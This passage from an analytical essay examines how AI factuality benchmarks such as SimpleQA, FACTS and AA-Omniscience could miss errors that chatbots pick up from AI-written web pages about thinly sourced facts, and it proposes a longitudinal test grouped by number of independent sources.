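All these benchmarks contain facts that are hard for models to recall, but such facts can still be easy to look up. Haas and colleagues report that models get nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when they can search. For almost every question, then, the web has a correct page that a model can find and recognise. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions.

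### Recent events

SimpleQA's cutoff of December 2023 lets researchers compare models with different training dates, but it excludes everything that has happened since. Fewer than 2% of AA-Omniscience's original questions had answers that first became available in 2025, the year it launched. The FACTS tests have no single cutoff, but they require stable answers.

A benchmark can include a recent event if the answer is stable, such as the opening date of a new bridge. But by the time researchers have written and checked the question and published the test, reporters have had months to cover the opening. In the earlier example of a news event, the false account led for only about a day. If a benchmark first included that event six months later, it would record a correct answer and miss the day when the false account led.

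Wei and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, FreshQA, that tests models on fast-changing facts, but a fact can change quickly and still be widely documented. Thousands of pages may report a new prime minister's name on the first day, while only one page reports a road accident from the same day.

### What tests without search can measure

SimpleQA Verified, FACTS Parametric and AA-Omniscience measure what a model can state from its training alone. They are useful for studying the wrong guesses that start the loop. They could also detect an error that a model had learned in training, if the test included a question about it, but not an error that reaches a chatbot through retrieval.

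FACTS Search does let models search, but about 83% of its questions were generated automatically from Wikipedia or Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. Human raters wrote the other 328 and deliberately made the answers hard to find. One example is how many solo studio albums the person with the most-followed Instagram account in 2017 had released before then. A model has to identify the person and count the albums, but both facts have plenty of sources. These questions are hard mainly because they combine several facts, and a few wrong AI-written pages about villages on the web would barely affect the results.

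The suite's document test, FACTS Grounding, gives a model a document and checks whether the answer is faithful to it. If the document were the walking website's page, the test would count 1923 as correct, even though it is wrong. Checking only faithfulness makes sense for a tool that summarises company reports, where the user has chosen the document. But a chatbot that searches the web chooses its own documents, so it also needs to judge whether they are right.

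### Different answers with the same score

An accuracy score doesn't measure where answers come from, so a chatbot can start repeating a published error without its score changing. Suppose it has no source for the footbridge and guesses 1908. After the walking website publishes 1923, the chatbot finds the page and answers 1923. Both answers are wrong, so its accuracy is the same, but the second answer comes with a link, and other chatbots may now give it too.

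A test that counts only right answers can also miss the effect if the chatbot now gives wrong answers to questions it used to decline. AA-Omniscience's net score would reflect this change, because it penalises wrong answers but not refusals.

A ranking by accuracy alone can place a model that makes more errors above one that makes fewer. On FACTS Parametric, OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But o3 declined to answer only 1.9% of the questions, compared with 13.3% for GPT-5, so o3 gave wrong answers to roughly 41% of them and GPT-5 to roughly 31%.

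The gap is wider between two leading models on AA-Omniscience v1.1. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions. Artificial Analysis reports that Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right. Together with its net score of 54, this implies about 59% right answers and 5% wrong ones. The model with lower accuracy would therefore add far fewer errors to the web if people published its answers.

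Answers can also stay correct while their sources change. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, accuracy barely changed even when most of the retrieved pages were synthetic. Because an accuracy score ignores sources by design, it can't be used to detect a growing dependence on AI-written pages before those pages start to be wrong.

### Errors in the answer key

A benchmark needs an answer key, and most makers get the answers from the web. If the web is wrong, the key may be wrong too. Suppose one SimpleQA annotator finds 1923 on the walking website and the other finds it on a travel site that copied the page. Their answers match and come from two domains, so the question passes. Chatbots then gain a point for repeating the error and lose one for giving the correct year, 1911. As the error spreads, models' scores on this question would rise.

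The two-domain rule doesn't prevent this because two websites aren't necessarily independent sources. Human checking doesn't prevent it either if the checkers use the same search results. Several benchmark makers also use AI systems in the process. Haas and colleagues used models that search the web to help compare sources, and Cheng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to draft each FACTS Parametric answer.

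None of the papers reports a wrong answer that came from an AI-written page, but ordinary mistakes do get into benchmarks. Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of SimpleQA's questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the benchmark has problems. Some questions were ambiguous or had several right answers. For others, reputable sources disagreed, as when Wikipedia and History.com gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

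Contamination by AI-written pages is probably rare in these benchmarks so far. SimpleQA relies heavily on Wikipedia, and its annotators worked when there was less AI text online. The risk is greater for a future test of obscure facts, since its makers would have fewer good pages to check against. They could avoid it by taking their answers from archives and other offline records.

### How an average hides a large change

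Even a benchmark that included thinly sourced facts could miss a sharp rise in errors about them if it reported only an average. To illustrate, suppose 20 of a test's 1,000 questions concern thinly sourced facts, and AI-written pages raise the error rate on those questions from 20% to 60% while nothing else changes.

| Type of fact | Questions | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
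| Thinly sourced | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| All others | 980 | 96 | 96 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 108 |

Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 89.2%, a drop of 0.8 percentage points. A score from 1,000 questions varies by chance, depending on which questions the makers chose. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.95 points. The drop is smaller than that, so a researcher would have no reason to think anything had changed.

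But the same change would mean wrong answers to another 0.8% of questions, or 8 million more for every billion asked. Anyone who asked about a thinly sourced fact would now usually get a wrong answer.

Adding questions to a test shrinks its margin of error only slowly. With new questions in each round, a researcher would need about 11,000 per round for a drop of 0.8 points to be twice the standard error of the difference. Cheng and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of about ±2 points for most scores on FACTS Parametric and FACTS Search, which is similar to the small test's margin. The headline FACTS score averages four tests, so a drop of 0.8 points on one of them would lower it by only 0.2 points.

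Asking the same questions in both rounds removes the variation caused by the choice of questions. If eight answers became wrong and no others changed, a careful researcher would notice. But chatbots' answers vary between runs, and companies keep replacing their models. If another 50 answers improved and 50 got worse for unrelated reasons, the standard error of the change would be about one point, again larger than the drop.

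The simplest solution is to score the 20 questions separately. An increase from four wrong answers to twelve is easy to see, even in such a small group. Cheng and colleagues recommend looking at their four tests separately, but the tests divide questions by task, not by how many sources each fact has.

### The New York Times test of AI Overviews

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test a live search product, Google's AI Overviews, on SimpleQA's questions and examine the pages its answers cited. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Times article as republished by the Miami Herald, reports that accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

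These results show that accuracy can improve while answers become harder to check. In its own account of the study, Oumi reports that only 39% of the overviews in the second round were both correct and fully supported by their sources.

That standard is strict, because an overview fails if any statement in it lacks support, even one unrelated to the question. The sources supported 67% of the individual claims. The unsupported third is about three times the share found in the Washington University research that NPR cited. One possible reason is that Oumi generally compared claims only with the passages that Google's links highlighted, so support elsewhere on a page would not count. Oumi also used AI models as judges and checked only a small sample of their decisions by hand. It has a commercial interest as well, because it builds software that detects unsupported claims.

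Google objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". If about 3% of the questions have problems, they could explain up to a third of the 9% of answers that Oumi marked wrong. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version are within about three points of each other. This suggests the errors don't change the result much, but it doesn't answer the objection about what people search for, since both versions use the same kind of question.

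Google's point about ordinary searches also weakens the article's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which is based on more than 5 trillion searches a year. The estimate holds only if nearly every search produces an AI Overview and is as difficult as a SimpleQA question, but people often search for something as simple as a company's login page.

The article's examples are more useful than the average for understanding how errors happen. When asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the AI Overview gave 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, as Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the next day. Google's answer linked to a Facebook post that didn't give the date, a travel blog that was imprecise about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. The detail is poorly documented, although Marley is very famous. FACTS Parametric's checkers might well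 have discarded the question because its sources conflict, even though the Gleaner's report settles the date.

Another AI Overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joining the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it linked to the organisation's member list, which included him. Oumi counted both answers as wrong in its accuracy figure. But better sources would probably have fixed only the Marley answer, since the system already had the right page for Ma.

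Checking links improves on measuring accuracy alone, but a linked page can support an answer and still be wrong. If an AI Overview gave 1923 for the footbridge and linked to the walking website, Oumi's method would classify the answer as incorrect but supported. The number of answers in that category would be a rough upper limit on errors taken from cited pages. Neither the article nor Oumi's account gives that number.

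### The benchmark makers' case

The makers have good reasons for their rules. Without an agreed answer, nobody can mark a response right or wrong, and a test full of disputed questions would mostly measure the opinions of whoever wrote the answer key. Wei and colleagues say they chose a narrow scope because it made factuality much easier to measure. They acknowledge that they don't know whether models that do well on short questions also write accurate long answers.

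Removing conflicts also improves comparisons between models. If two models differ by two points and 3% of the answer key is unreliable, the higher-scoring one may only have matched more of the key's errors. A company choosing a model for customer service needs to avoid this problem more than it needs to know how models handle rarely documented facts, such as those about footbridges.

The averages in question don't come from typical use. Wei and colleagues kept only questions that at least one OpenAI model had got wrong, and FACTS Parametric includes only questions that five models failed. A score of 76% on such a test doesn't mean that users get wrong answers 24% of the time. The makers can also fairly argue for reporting an average, because if 98% of users' questions concern well-covered facts, a model that improves on those helps nearly everyone. But they could add a group of thinly sourced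 facts without making the tests less representative, since the tests are already hard by design.

Such facts can also meet the requirement for an agreed answer. The footbridge's date is in the county archive, and two researchers who read the record would agree on it, regardless of what is on the web. These facts can still be scored, but checking them is slower and more expensive because web pages don't agree on them.

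### Tests of rare facts

PopQA, an early benchmark built specifically for obscure subjects, appeared in 2022. Its roughly 14,000 questions come from the database Wikidata, and it measures each subject's popularity by visits to its Wikipedia page. This lets researchers compare models on famous and obscure subjects instead of relying on one average. But page visits don't measure how many sources document a subject. A little-read article may cite several good books, and even a popular article may contain a date that nobody has checked.

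Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, went further by testing facts on which sources disagree. They searched web pages that developers' quality filters would normally remove from training text. Software grouped pages on similar subjects, and a language model looked for pairs that gave incompatible accounts of the same fact. Another model wrote 8,254 questions from 4,127 such conflicts, and 1,094 questions remained after automated checks, a web search and human review.

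One question is about Mother Teresa's reported birth date, which is 26 August 1910 on one page and 27 August on another. A model gets full credit only if it gives both dates. Kimi K3, the best of the 32 models, gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions, only one on 45.3%, and no valid answer on 2.4%. An ordinary test with a single expected answer could miss this problem, because a model that gives the expected date gets full marks whether or not it can report that sources disagree.

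Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents supported each account. Models were more likely to recall both accounts when more documents supported the less common one. Counting documents is a useful step towards grouping questions by number of sources, although it doesn't show which documents are independent or who wrote them.

The benchmark would still miss the footbridge error. It includes a question only if authoritative sources outside the original pages support both accounts, so an error found only on a few AI-written pages wouldn't qualify. It also tests models without search. Because it counts both accounts as valid, it can't show whether models are adopting false ones. If the false 1923 date appeared on an authoritative site, a model would have to include it to get full credit.

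The low failure rate also suggests that many of the facts are not extremely rare. For example, Mother Teresa's birth date is not extremely rare, even if the page that gives it as 27 August is obscure.

### A test that could detect the effect

The study of bridges in a county archive could be a better test if researchers grouped the facts by number of independent human sources and asked chatbots the same questions over time. They could start with about 1,000 facts from offline records, covering old court rules and the founding dates of small firms as well as bridges.

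After tracing the pages that state each fact, researchers would sort the facts into five groups of 200 by number of independent human sources: zero, one, two, three to nine, and ten or more. The kinds of fact should be similar across the groups, because comparing village bridges with famous battles would mix the effect of scarcity with other differences.

Every three months, they would put the questions to several chatbots with search on, and again with it off. They would ask each question several times and record right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. They would also save the pages that each chatbot cited and, where possible, those it retrieved without citing. From these they could calculate the exposure share and check whether a wrong answer appeared on an AI-written page.

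If recirculated errors are increasing, the error rate should rise most in the groups with the fewest sources and hardly at all in the group with ten or more. With 200 questions in a group, even an increase from 20% to 30% would be a little over twice its standard error. The whole test would be no larger than SimpleQA Verified.

The wrong answers would also provide evidence, because guessed dates tend to vary. If several chatbots start giving 1923 soon after a page with that date appears, the date probably came from that page or a copy of it.

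Companies will replace their models during the study, which could change the results even if the web stays the same. To isolate the web's effect, researchers could keep one open model fixed and give it the pages saved in each round. If its errors increase, the pages have become worse or more misleading. Researchers could also give each new model the pages from the first round to measure how much changing the model affects the results.

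Recent events need a faster testing schedule. Researchers could choose local events as they happen, such as council votes and road accidents, and ask AI models about them after six hours, one day, one week and one month. They would mark the answers once an official record was available. This would show how long errors last and whether they disappear when human-written reports appear.

The researchers would have to keep the questions and answers private until the study ended. If they published a list of 200 footbridges with the correct dates, they would fill the gaps they were trying to study, much as press coverage did for the hot-dog ranking. Cheng and colleagues already keep part of the FACTS questions private, though they do so to stop developers from tuning models to the test.

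The main obstacle is the work of tracing sources and deciding which pages a person wrote. Many of the chosen facts may also never appear on an AI-written page, so a study that began with 200 facts in a group might end with only a few useful cases. Even that result would show that AI-written pages rarely cover the most obscure subjects.
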